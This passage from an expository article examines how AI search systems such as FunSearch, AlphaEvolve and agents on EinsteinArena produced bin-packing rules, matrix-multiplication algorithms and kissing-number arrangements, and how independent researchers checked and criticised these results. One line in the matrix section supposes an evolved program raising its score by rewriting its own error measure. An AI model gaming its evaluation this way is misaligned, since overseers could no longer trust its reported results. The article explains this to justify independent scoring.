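To check this reading, Herrmann and Pallez replaced the list with a smoother version with only the two thresholds, 7 and 21. On 1,000 new instances of 500 items, the smoother version used the same number of bins as the original 68.8% of the time and never differed by more than one. The original beat best fit by 2.0% on average, close to the 2.1% calculated from the published OR3 figures, so an independent test supports that row of the table.

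They also found that best fit does better on average for sequences of fewer than about 90 items, because the evolved rule keeps bins open for items that never come.

### Valid packings, limited claims

In the fixed code, the rule can choose only bins with enough room, so every packing is valid and the scorer avoids the kind of error that accepted K(2,3) in the graph example. However, the score is an average over a handful of sequences from one distribution, so it tests the rule on only a narrow range of inputs.

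The test sets partly address this because they contain only sequences that the search never used, so the rules can't have succeeded just by exploiting quirks of the training sequences. The test results are decent statistical evidence of the rules' average performance on those two distributions. They don't support any claim about other distributions or the worst case.

It is easy to construct a sequence on which the OR rule does badly. Suppose every item has size 70. A bin of capacity 150 holds two of them with 10 units to spare, and best fit packs them that way. But 10 is in the range of gaps that the OR rule never leaves, so it opens a new bin for every item and uses twice as many bins as necessary. Best fit can't do this badly on a long sequence, because it uses at most about 1.7 times the optimal number of bins, whatever the items (*ORL*, 2019).

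Size 70 is well within the range of 20 to 100 that the search trained on. But a random sequence from that range almost never consists only of 70s, so the average score doesn't reflect this failure, which a factory that makes identical parts would encounter immediately.

A proof can sometimes extend a claim beyond the cases tested, as with some of AlphaEvolve's constructions that were scored only on sampled primes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues offer no such proof for their packing rules.

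### Twelve other datasets

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five evolved rules and five classical ones more broadly, on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch. The other two came from *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), a successor method that, like FunSearch, scored rules on five Weibull instances of 5,000 items each. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. Many of the instances were designed for packing with all items known in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items in those instances into random order.

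They measured the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded the total item size divided by the bin capacity. This lower bound is simpler than the one in FunSearch's table, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

Best fit came first overall, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. It had the best or joint-best result on 10 of the 12 datasets. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one with item sizes from a Weibull distribution with different parameters. It used on average 113.21% more bins than the lower bound.

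The best OR rule came second overall, probably because it is nearly the same as first fit on large bins, and first fit is a good rule for general use. The thresholds in its code are fixed numbers of units, the largest of them 21. When a bin holds 10,000 units, almost every placement leaves more than 21 units free, and in that case the rule takes the first bin with room. Its ranking may therefore not be evidence that it captures something general about packing.

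The two datasets where best fit lost match this pattern. A shorter FunSearch rule for the OR data won outright on one, and a rule from *Evolution of Heuristics* won on the other. Both datasets have bin capacities between 100 and 150, about the same as in training.

Sim and colleagues also searched, for each rule, for 100 orderings of items on which that rule alone used the fewest bins, with item sizes from 20 to 100. They found such orderings for every rule except next fit, a classical rule that keeps only one bin open. Then they tried each rule on the 800 instances that other rules had won. The short OR rule came within 1% of the winner on 28% of them, the best OR rule on 20%, and best fit on 12%. On the 12 original datasets, best fit scored 40% on the same measure, the best OR rule 30%, and the short one 27%.

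So the OR rules still perform well when the items are reordered, even in an order chosen to favour another rule, but they perform poorly when the item sizes come from a different distribution. They seem to have adapted to a distribution of sizes, which is a milder fault than adapting to 20 particular sequences.

In another experiment, Sim and colleagues used a standard tool to re-tune the numerical constants in four of the evolved rules on new instances from the original training distributions. The average excess over the whole collection changed by no more than 2.5%. They suggest that the rules are so specialised that no amount of tuning can help, but the experiment doesn't support that conclusion because they didn't try the obvious alternative of tuning a rule for each new distribution.

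### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez did try it. They first needed a form simple enough to tune, which wasn't apparent from the Weibull rule. That rule scores each bin with a three-term formula, then subtracts the score of the bin before it in the computer's list. Whether a bin gets the item therefore depends partly on its neighbour in the list, for no obvious reason.

Reading the code did not fully explain the Weibull rule, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with worst fit, the rule that picks the emptiest open bin. Roughly, the Weibull rule takes a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise it picks the emptiest open bin if about 20 units will remain, and opens a new bin if not. The 20 comes from the formula when the bins have capacity 100 and is not written in the code. There is no reason to expect the formula to give a sensible number for other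 capacities.

The Weibull rule and the OR rule therefore follow the same principle, and Herrmann and Pallez turned it into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If some bin would have at most a units left, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins that would have at least b units left, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

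For the OR distribution, the best setting they found was a = 5 and b = 24, with first fit in the second step. On average, it used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's best OR rule and 2.71% fewer than best fit. For the Weibull distribution, the best setting was a = 1 and b = 21, with worst fit in the second step. It used 0.12% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule and 3.39% fewer than best fit. Several nearby settings did about as well. All their experiments, including the tuning, ran within a few minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed about a million samples from a language model.

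The 0.12% lead is too small to matter to most users. Herrmann and Pallez also chose a and b separately for each distribution, so their rule is as specialised as FunSearch's once those numbers are fixed. It also fails on the sequence of 70s, because with b = 24 it won't leave a gap of 10 either. Its advantage is that anyone can re-tune it for a new distribution. When Herrmann and Pallez re-tuned it for several other uniform and Weibull distributions, it beat both the classical and the evolved rules on all of them.

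### Was it a discovery?

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin packing results don't amount to a mathematical discovery. They argue in part that nobody had studied these particular distributions, so beating best fit on them didn't settle an established question. Of the 744 papers that had cited the FunSearch paper by October 2025, 91 mentioned bin packing, and Herrmann and Pallez found none that reused the ideas in the evolved rules.

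This is partly unfair to the original paper. Romera-Paredes and colleagues make their claim about established open problems mainly for cap sets, and present bin packing to show that the method works on other kinds of problem. The simple rule also came from studying FunSearch's output. Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs. They also admit that their study resembles the collaboration FunSearch's developers had in mind, in which people work out what is interesting about the search's suggestions.

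Their argument about interpretability is better supported. FunSearch's developers say that its programs tend to be easier to understand than a bare list of numbers. That was an advantage for the 512-point cap set, where the code helped people find a pattern. But although the Weibull rule is only four lines long, two specialists had to treat it as a black box and run experiments on it.

The idea of evolving packing rules for a particular kind of data also predates FunSearch. In *CHAMP*, a rule is a large table with a score for every possible decision. A genetic algorithm searches for good tables by recombining and randomly changing a population of candidates, and a packing simulator scores them. The rules it found gave the best results for almost all of the item generators tested. *Heuristic generation via parameter tuning for online bin packing* (Yarimcam, Asta and colleagues, 2014) treated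 the same task as parameter tuning, nine years before FunSearch. These earlier rules are tables, though, while FunSearch's are short programs.

Neither Sim and colleagues nor Herrmann and Pallez tested the evolved rules against these tables. They also left out a strong older rule called Sum of Squares, which is designed to avoid having many open bins filled to the same level. According to *ORL*, it is provably close to optimal, up to constant factors, as the sequence grows longer. It doesn't require knowing the distribution in advance. FunSearch's most impressive figures are for very long sequences, where Sum of Squares would have been a harder baseline to beat than best fit. Without that comparison, the table shows that FunSearch beat the two most common rules, but not whether it beats the best available ones.

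### When a specialised rule is enough

A user may not mind that a rule fails on other people's data. For example, a warehouse that ships the same mix of parcels every day doesn't need a rule that performs well on bins of capacity 1.5 million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected "automatically-tailored algorithms" to become common, and noted that a short program is easier to deploy than a neural network. Among their critics, Sim and colleagues agree that the evolved rules clearly beat the classical ones on the kind of instance the rules were trained on, and Herrmann and Pallez agree that such rules can be useful in applied settings.

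Some later work treats specialisation as the goal. *Beyond Average Performance* (2026) describes a method that groups instances and evolves a separate algorithm for each group. Its packing data include uniform sizes, Weibull sizes, and a mixture in which every item takes up either 10–20% or 80–90% of a bin. One rule might not suit all three, because a small item in the mixture can fill a 15% gap, while the OR rule avoids leaving gaps of about that size.

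The defence holds as long as the user's items come from the distribution the scorer used, and keep coming from it. The sequence must also be long enough, since the evolved OR rule does worse than best fit below about 90 items. If the product range changes, the rule may do worse than best fit without any visible error, because every packing will still be valid.

Even for a user with stable data, the evolved rule is worth the extra effort only if it performs sufficiently better than a rule with two thresholds tuned on a laptop. A sensible trial would run both rules and best fit on last month's real items, in the order they arrived.

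## Multiplying four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications

Packing rules and methods for multiplying matrices must both work on new inputs. A scorer can only test a packing rule on examples, but a finite calculation can check a multiplication method for every possible input.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, you pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the entries in order and add up the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top left entry of the product C is

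c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21,

and the other three entries follow the same pattern. That takes two multiplications for each of four entries, or eight in all. For 4×4 matrices it takes four multiplications for each of 16 entries, or 64. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48.

### Strassen's method

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that 2×2 matrices need only seven multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his seven products like this:

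- p1 = a11(b12 − b22)
- p2 = (a11 + a12)b22
- p3 = (a21 + a22)b11
- p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
- p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- p6 = a22(b21 − b11)
- p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)

The entries of C are then c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6, c12 = p1 + p2, c21 = p3 + p6 and c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3. For c12, expanding the brackets gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct entry, a11·b12 + a12·b22.

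This saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it helps when the entries are themselves large matrices but not when they are single numbers. You can cut a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix into four 500 × 500 blocks and apply the same formulas to the blocks. Multiplying two such blocks in the ordinary way takes 125 million multiplications, while adding them takes only 250,000 additions. So for large matrices, the number of block multiplications largely determines the running time.

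Using Strassen's method again inside each block multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applied recursively to n × n matrices, the method takes a number of steps that grows like n^2.807, compared with n^3 for the ordinary method. A 4×4 method with 48 multiplications lowers the exponent to about 2.792. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, that means about 255 million multiplications of single numbers, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1.07 billion for the ordinary one.

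The repetition works only because every product above has entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right. Blocks are matrices, and unlike numbers, matrices usually give a different product when their order is reversed.

### An algorithm as a sum of rank-one tensors

To search for such methods, mathematicians represent matrix multiplication as a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers that records which products belong in each entry of C. For 2×2 matrices the array has 4 × 4 × 4 positions, because A, B and C have four entries each (Chen and Jiang, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). The position for a11, b12 and c12 holds a 1 because a11·b12 is part of c12, and the position for a11, b12 and c22 holds a 0 because a11·b12 is not part of c22. The array has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method. For 4×4 matrices the array has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 positions,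 of which 64 hold 1s and the rest hold 0s.

Each multiplication in an algorithm adds something to this array. Strassen's p1 is the product of a11 and b12 − b22, and it is added into c12 and c22. Three lists of coefficients describe it completely: (1, 0, 0, 0) for the entries of A, (0, 1, 0, −1) for those of B, and (0, 1, 0, 1) for those of C. Its contribution at any position is the product of three numbers, one from each list. An array built from three lists in this way is called a rank-one tensor.

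The contribution of p1 is nonzero at four positions. The target array has a 1 at one of them, a11·b12 in c12, and a 0 at the other three, so p1's contributions to those three must cancel. The products p2, p5 and p7 each cancel one.

An algorithm with r multiplications is therefore a collection of r rank-one tensors that add up exactly to the target array. Tensor rank is the smallest r for which this is possible. For 2×2 matrices the rank is 7, so no algorithm can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For 3×3 matrices, the best known algorithm uses 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether that is the minimum.

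A 4×4 algorithm with 48 multiplications has three lists of 16 coefficients for each multiplication, or 2,304 numbers to find in total. These numbers must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each position in the array.

### What AlphaEvolve evolved

The language models in AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for these 2,304 coefficients rather than writing the coefficients themselves, so this is an example of search mode. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard numerical optimiser, which begins with random coefficients, measures how far the sum they define is from the target array, then repeatedly adjusts every coefficient slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

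The scorer ran each candidate program on a set of matrix sizes, several times per size with different random starting points. For each size, it recorded the lowest number of multiplications the program achieved and the share of runs that achieved it. The lowest number rarely changes, so the share helps distinguish between programs with the same result. If two programs both reach 49, the search can favor the one that does so in more of its runs.

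The white paper prints one set of changes to the starting program, made over 15 successive rewrites. The evolved program adds random noise to the coefficients, reduces it as the run goes on, and penalises very large coefficients. A further penalty, which starts at zero and grows during the run, pulls coefficients toward whole numbers and halves. Novikov and colleagues had asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt, so the idea behind this last penalty was partly theirs. The starting program also used complex numbers (numbers of the form x + yi, where i² = −1), so the language model didn't have to add them.

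The evolved program adds noise to the target array and sometimes replaces coefficients with random values, which a comment in the code describes as a way to encourage exploration. The scorer evaluates only the final coefficients. If it had relied on the program's own measure of error, the program could have raised its score just by rewriting that measure.

### From nearly right to exactly right

A numerical optimiser produces coefficients like 0.4998 and −1.0003, so the rank-one tensors built from them add up only approximately to the target. An approximate solution doesn't prove that an exact one exists, however small the error is. Some tensors of rank 3 can be approximated as closely as you like by sums of two rank-one tensors, with coefficients that grow without limit as the error shrinks.

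The scorer therefore rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole number or half, so that 0.4998 becomes 0.5 and −1.0003 becomes −1. For complex coefficients, this applies to the parts x and y separately. Rounding can ruin a solution that was nearly right, but if the rounded coefficients still add up to the target array, no error remains to argue about. (Sphere arrangements need more work than this, because their exact coordinates are rarely so simple.)

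The final comparison needs no tolerance for rounding error, because doubling every coefficient makes them all whole numbers. Doubling also makes each product of three coefficients eight times as large, so the 48 rank-one tensors must add up to 8 at 64 positions and 0 at the other 4,032. The whole calculation takes a few hundred thousand multiplications of small whole numbers, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

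Passing this test proves that the algorithm works for all 4×4 matrices, because if the coefficients match at all 4,096 positions, expanding the brackets gives the right formula for every entry of C. Novikov and colleagues published the coefficients, so readers can run the check themselves.

### Fourteen improved sizes

The 4×4 result is one of 16 that the white paper lists. In the table, the numbers in the last two columns are multiplications.

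| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 2×4 by 4×7 | 46 | 45 |
| 2×4 by 4×8 | 52 | 51 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 48 | 47 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 (complex) |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 75 | 74 |
| 3×5 by 5×6 | 70 | 68 |
| 3×5 by 5×7 | 82 | 80 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 (complex) |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×4 by 4×7 | 87 | 85 |
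| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 (complex) |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved 14 of these and matched the other two. It matched or beat the best known result for every combination of dimensions up to 5. Most of the results, including the one for 4×4 matrices, came from a simple starting program. For some sizes, the team got better results by adding its own ideas to the starting program.

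The 14 improvements aren't all separate discoveries. To multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix, you can split the wider one into two 4×4 halves and multiply each separately, so a 4×4 method with 48 multiplications gives a 4×8 method with 96. The previous best, 98, is likewise twice the earlier 4×4 count of 49.

The table also shows only the sizes the team chose to list. In 2013, Alexey Smirnov published a method for multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications. Combined with two rearranged copies of itself, it multiplies 54×54 matrices with 40³ = 64,000 multiplications, for an exponent of about 2.774. This is better than the 2.792 from AlphaEvolve's 4×4 method. Theorists have known methods with exponents below 2.38 since 1990, but these would be faster only on matrices far larger than any computer could hold. So AlphaEvolve improved the record for 4×4 matrices, but not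 for large matrices in general.

### Getting rid of the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's 4×4 algorithm works on matrices of real numbers, since these are also complex numbers. But it multiplies them by coefficients that contain i, so the intermediate results are complex even when the input and output are real. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so Strassen's algorithm, which uses 49 real multiplications, takes less computation when the matrices are real. The scorer counted only multiplications, so avoiding complex numbers didn't improve the score.

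Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers in June 2025, a month after the white paper, by using a change of basis. This method applies the algorithm to UAV⁻¹ and VBW⁻¹ instead of A and B, where U, V and W are fixed invertible matrices. The V⁻¹ and V cancel, so the result is U(AB)W⁻¹, and multiplying by U⁻¹ on the left and W on the right recovers AB. Because U, V and W are fixed, these steps change only the coefficients in the algorithm's sums. The algorithm still uses 48 multiplications, but the new coefficients may be simpler.

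To find suitable matrices, Dumas and colleagues used the algorithm's symmetries, which are changes of basis that only reorder its 48 products. They used a group of 32 symmetries that splits the products into two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and can generate each family from a single member. So to make the whole algorithm rational, it was enough to find a change of basis that removed i from one product in each family and from four symmetries that generate the group. They found one in which U and V contain only 0, ±1 and ±i, and W changes nothing.

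The resulting algorithm uses 48 multiplications and only rational coefficients, such as 1/2 and 1/8. It works in any number system where you can divide by 2. The paper includes a program and a command for verifying the algorithm. Because a change of basis is reversible, verifying the rational algorithm also independently verifies AlphaEvolve's.

The same approach removed the complex numbers from the 63-multiplication method for 3×4 and 4×7 matrices. Using the rational 4×4 method twice gives a rational method for the 4×8 case. All three results marked as complex in the table now have rational versions, which people found by studying the output rather than running the search again.

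### Fewer multiplications, more additions

The scorer also did not count additions. When the matrices are split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, the first rational version needs 315 additions and scalings of blocks, while two rounds of Strassen's method need the equivalent of 198. If each block has m rows, the one multiplication saved avoids about 2m³ operations, and the 117 extra additions and scalings add 117m². By this count, the new method uses fewer operations when the blocks have about 60 rows or more, but each use can save at most one multiplication in 49, or about 2%.

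Dumas and colleagues have since reduced the 315 operations to 230. They describe their rational version as a first step toward showing that the method is practical, because a fast implementation also has to limit temporary storage and use the processor's cache well. Inefficiency in either could easily cancel a 2% saving.

AlphaEvolve's scorer also did not measure rounding error, so it would give every 48-multiplication version of the algorithm the same score. The algorithm is mathematically exact, but computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits, and fast methods tend to lose more accuracy than the ordinary one. In a follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched through changes of basis for a version that loses less accuracy. In nearly all of their tests on random matrices,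 it was more accurate than the other fast methods, including Strassen's. Strassen's method is still slightly better under one common bound on the worst-case error.

### Older methods that assume ab = ba

The white paper's abstract describes the result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" in 56 years. Older methods also multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but they apply to different settings.

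The trick behind them is due to Shmuel Winograd, who published it in 1968, a year before Strassen's result. To calculate a1·b1 + a2·b2, multiply out

(a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) = a1·a2 + a1·b1 + b2·a2 + b2·b1.

If b2·a2 equals a2·b2, then subtracting a1·a2 and b2·b1 leaves the sum you wanted. This takes three multiplications instead of two, but a1·a2 depends only on the row of A, so you can calculate it once and reuse it for every column of B. Similarly, b2·b1 depends only on the column of B, so you can reuse it for every row of A.

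For 4×4 matrices, each row and each column contains two pairs, so the reusable parts take 16 multiplications. Each of the 16 entries of C then requires two more, which adds 32 and brings the total to 48, the same number AlphaEvolve reached 57 years later. Abraham Waksman refined the idea in 1970 and reduced the total to 46. Andreas Rosowski's more general 2019 method also uses 46 for this size.

All three methods assume that the entries commute, meaning that ab = ba. Winograd's trick, for example, replaces b2·a2 with a2·b2. Blocks are matrices, which don't always commute. Suppose one 2×2 matrix has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and another has a 1 in the bottom left and zeros elsewhere. Their product has a 1 in the top left corner if you multiply them in one order, and in the bottom right if you use the other. These methods therefore fail on blocks, so you can't apply them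 recursively to get a better exponent for large matrices. Winograd's trick also multiplies entries of A by each other, so it isn't a sum of rank-one tensors of the kind described above.

Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but note that these don't correspond to decompositions of the tensor and can't be applied recursively. This answers the objection well, and the scorer enforced the distinction automatically because it accepted only tensor decompositions.

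The abstract's wording is still misleading. It describes a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, but because complex numbers commute, Waksman's method can multiply a single pair with only 46. The claim to have improved on Strassen makes sense only for methods that also work on blocks, which the paper explains only in a footnote on page 10.

### Who reached 48 first

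The objection based on Igor Kaporin's work is harder to answer. In November 2024, six months before the white paper, he published *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*. The Brent equations are the conditions on the coefficients described above, and there are 4,096 of them for 4×4 matrices. Dumas and colleagues say that Kaporin had announced a similar result to AlphaEvolve's, and their follow-up describes it as a tensor decomposition, so the defence that works against Waksman and Rosowski doesn't apply. Judging by the title, his approach was also similar, since least squares means adjusting numbers to minimise a total squared error.

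No change of basis turns Kaporin's algorithm into AlphaEvolve's. A change of basis can remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's decomposition, but according to Dumas and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Yoav Moran, Oded Schwartz and Shuncheng Yuan shows that none can remove them from Kaporin's. AlphaEvolve's algorithm has also proved more useful.

But the white paper also says that AlphaEvolve is the first method to find a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex 4×4 matrices of this kind. That claim is false if Kaporin's decomposition is correct. Moran and colleagues apparently analysed it as a genuine decomposition, which is decent evidence that it is. A scorer that adds up rank-one tensors can't check whether a result is new, because that depends on what other people have published.

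In 2022, AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that treated the decomposition as a game and learned to play it, found a 47-multiplication method for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, a position in the array where the contributions add up to 2 counts as correct when the target is 0. The method doesn't carry over to ordinary numbers, where 2 and 0 are different, so it doesn't affect the 48-multiplication claim.

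Strassen's count of 49 multiplications stood for more than half a century among methods that work on blocks and in ordinary arithmetic. Kaporin probably beat it in 2024, a year before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose system, found a different algorithm with 48 multiplications, which led within weeks to the first version without complex numbers known to Dumas and colleagues.

In the July 2026 revision of their first paper, Dumas and colleagues still give 48 multiplications for ordinary arithmetic and 47 for arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0, and mention nothing lower for either. It is unknown whether 47 is possible with ordinary numbers, because a decomposition with 48 products gives only an upper bound on the rank.

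## Kissing spheres and packings: rounding error and tolerance

Rounding was enough to make AlphaEvolve's approximate matrix algorithm exact, because the coefficients were close to whole numbers or halves. Arrangements of spheres rarely have such simple coordinates, so turning a good score into a proof takes more work.

The kissing number in dimension n is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In the plane it is 6, as you can check with coins. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether the answer in three dimensions was 12 or 13. It is 12, but the proof came more than two centuries later, as Yang, Zhao and colleagues recount in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026).

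### From 592 to 604 in eleven dimensions

Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 11, the best lower bound was 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 2025. The following year the bound rose to 604 on EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and build on each other's work. Its developers describe how this happened in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026).

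The record was still 604 in September 2026, according to *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026). A table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) gives 868 as the best upper bound, so the true value could be much higher.

AlphaEvolve's gain of one sphere is small by the standards of the field. Cohn and Li raised the lower bounds in dimensions 17 to 21 by between 256 and 2,048 spheres, the first improvements there since 1967. They changed which coordinates have minus signs in a known construction, which made room for more spheres, and their proof doesn't need a computer. AlphaEvolve's 593 was still a new lower bound, and it held until the EinsteinArena result.

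Other dimensions have been harder for this kind of search. *GigaEvo* (2025) describes an open framework, similar to AlphaEvolve, that was used to try to beat the record of 840 in dimension 12 but only matched it. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun have since reached 841 by deforming an arrangement of 840 until one more point fitted.

### Scoring an arrangement that doesn't fit yet

AlphaEvolve's scorer fixes the number of spheres and measures how much they overlap because, as with the graphs, rejecting every arrangement with an overlap would give the search no sign of progress.

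Give every sphere radius 1 and put the centre of the central sphere at the origin. The other centres are then at distance 2 from the origin, and two spheres overlap exactly when their centres are less than 2 apart. If d_ij is the distance between centres i and j, the score is

loss = Σ max(0, 2 − d_ij), summed over all pairs i < j.

There are 175,528 pairs among 593 spheres. A pair that doesn't overlap adds nothing to the total, and a pair with centres 1.9 apart adds 0.1. The goal of the search is to reduce the total to zero.

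Georgiev and colleagues made a similar choice for a problem about cylinders that all touch each other. They used a score based on distances instead of counting the touching cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. They also found it highly effective to work on several dimensions and numbers of points in one experiment, because a search program that does well on one geometric problem is often a good start on another.

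### Why a loss of 10^−20 is not yet a proof

The first problem is rounding. By default, most programs store numbers to about 16 significant digits. The closest number below 2 that they can represent is about 2.2 × 10^−16 away, so they round a distance of 2 − 10^−20 to 2. An arrangement with tiny overlaps can therefore get a computed loss of exactly zero. A valid arrangement can also get a small positive loss, because many of its spheres touch and rounding may push some of the computed distances between their centers below 2.

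After launching the problem on EinsteinArena, Bianchi and colleagues found that ordinary precision wasn't enough to tell valid arrangements from invalid ones, so they rewrote the scorer to use 80 digits.

Computing with more digits detects smaller overlaps, but an arrangement with an overlap of 10^−20 is still invalid. The question is whether a valid arrangement exists nearby.

For coins this is easy. If you try to fit seven coins around an eighth, the best you can do is space them evenly, which gives a loss of about 1.85. So if someone found seven coins with a loss of 0.01, you could conclude that seven fit. (They don't, so nobody will.)

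The same reasoning works in principle in any dimension. The centres all lie on a fixed sphere, so if a series of arrangements had losses approaching zero, some of them would converge to an arrangement with a loss of exactly zero. If 593 spheres didn't fit, then, the loss could never go below some positive number. (Approximate matrix algorithms have no such guarantee, because their coefficients can grow without limit.) But this number is hard to calculate for hundreds of spheres in eleven dimensions, so you can't tell whether 10^−20 is below it.

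Georgiev and colleagues say that when the loss was below about 10^−20, they could use simple mathematical results to prove that the approximate solution could be turned into an exact one. The proof is an extra step after the search.

### An exact check with whole numbers

According to *GigaEvo*, AlphaEvolve's approach to kissing numbers uses vectors with integer entries. The vectors can differ in length because only their directions matter. Each sphere's centre is placed at distance 2 along one of these directions. Two such spheres avoid overlapping exactly when the angle between their directions is at least 60 degrees.

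A simple condition guarantees this. Take a collection of nonzero vectors, let L be the length of the longest, and suppose every two of them are at least L apart. Any two vectors x and y form a triangle with the origin. The sides that meet at the origin have lengths |x| and |y|, which are at most L, and the third side has length |x − y|, which is at least L. The largest angle in a triangle is opposite the longest side, so the angle at the origin is the largest. Since the three angles add up to 180 degrees, this angle is at least 60 degrees.

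With integer vectors, a computer can check this without rounding. The squared length of a vector and the squared distance between two vectors are both sums of squares of integers, so they are integers too. The program only has to compare the smallest squared distance with the largest squared length.

For example, 12 three-dimensional vectors have two entries equal to 1 or −1 and one entry equal to 0, such as (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), since there are three places for the 0 and four choices of signs. Each has squared length 2. The difference between (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) is (0, 1, −1), which also has squared length 2. No two of the vectors are closer than that, because the entries of each add up to an even number, so the entries of any difference do too, and a nonzero integer vector with an even sum has squared length at least 2. The smallest squared distance equals the largest squared length,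 so the check succeeds and 12 spheres fit.

The condition that the vectors are nonzero is easy to overlook, but it is necessary. Suppose you add (0, 0, 0) to the 12 vectors. Its squared distance from each of the others is 2, and the largest squared length is still 2, so a scorer that only compares these two numbers would accept 13 spheres in three dimensions, which is impossible. The zero vector has no direction, so it does not specify a position for the thirteenth sphere.

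The obvious way to get integer vectors from a numerical search is to multiply all the coordinates by a large number M and round them. In eleven dimensions, rounding moves each vector by at most √11/2, or about 1.66, no matter how large M is. If the original vectors have length 1 and are at least 1 + s apart, then after scaling and rounding, the longest has length at most M + 1.66, and the distances between them are at least M(1 + s) − 3.32. The check is therefore certain to succeed once Ms is about 5. If s is 10^−10, an M of 50 billion is enough.

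This works only if there is some slack. If two spheres touch and can't move apart, s is zero and no value of M guarantees success. You then have to find the exact coordinates some other way.

### Exact coordinates for 604 spheres

This happened on EinsteinArena, where the first target was 594 spheres. For a long time the best arrangements had a loss of about 0.156, until a different arrangement reduced it to 0.0119. Later submissions kept the same 17,088 pairs close to touching and reduced the loss by many orders of magnitude.

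One agent, KawaiiCorgi, then replaced the loss with a simpler one based on inner products. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of length 2, the squared distance is 8 minus twice the inner product, so two spheres touch when the inner product is 2 and overlap when it is larger. The agent adjusted the arrangement until the squared differences between the inner products and 2 were tiny, which cut the loss from about 10^−10 to about 10^−50.

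That still wasn't a valid arrangement, but most of the inner products were now very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. The very small loss was useful here mainly because it made this pattern visible. The agent then rounded the structure to make these values exact, which gave a provably valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

The same technique worked up to 600 spheres. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 had 496 vectors in common, and building on those led to 604. Bianchi and colleagues give all 604 vectors explicitly, each with squared length 4:

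- 16 vectors have a single nonzero entry, 2 or −2, in one of the first eight positions.
- 480 vectors have four entries equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. They use 30 different sets of four positions, with every choice of signs.
- 96 vectors have entries of 1 or −1 in two of the first eight positions, and √2·u or −√2·u in the last three, where u is one of the vectors (2, 1, 2)/3, (2, −2, −1)/3 and (1, 2, −2)/3.
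- 12 vectors have zeros in the first eight positions and, in the last three, √2 times the sum or difference of two of these u vectors, with either sign in front.

You can check most of the inner products by hand, because the three u vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. For example, if two of the 96 vectors have the same first eight entries but different u vectors, their inner product is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so those spheres touch.

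The interesting cases are those where √2 doesn't cancel. Some of the 480 vectors have three nonzero entries among the first eight positions and one among the last three. The inner product of such a vector with one of the 96 is at most 1 + (2/3)√2. This is at most 2 if 2√2 ≤ 3, which squaring reduces to 8 ≤ 9. With one of the 12, the inner product is at most (4/3)√2, and the condition becomes 32 ≤ 36. Both conditions hold and can be checked without decimal approximations.

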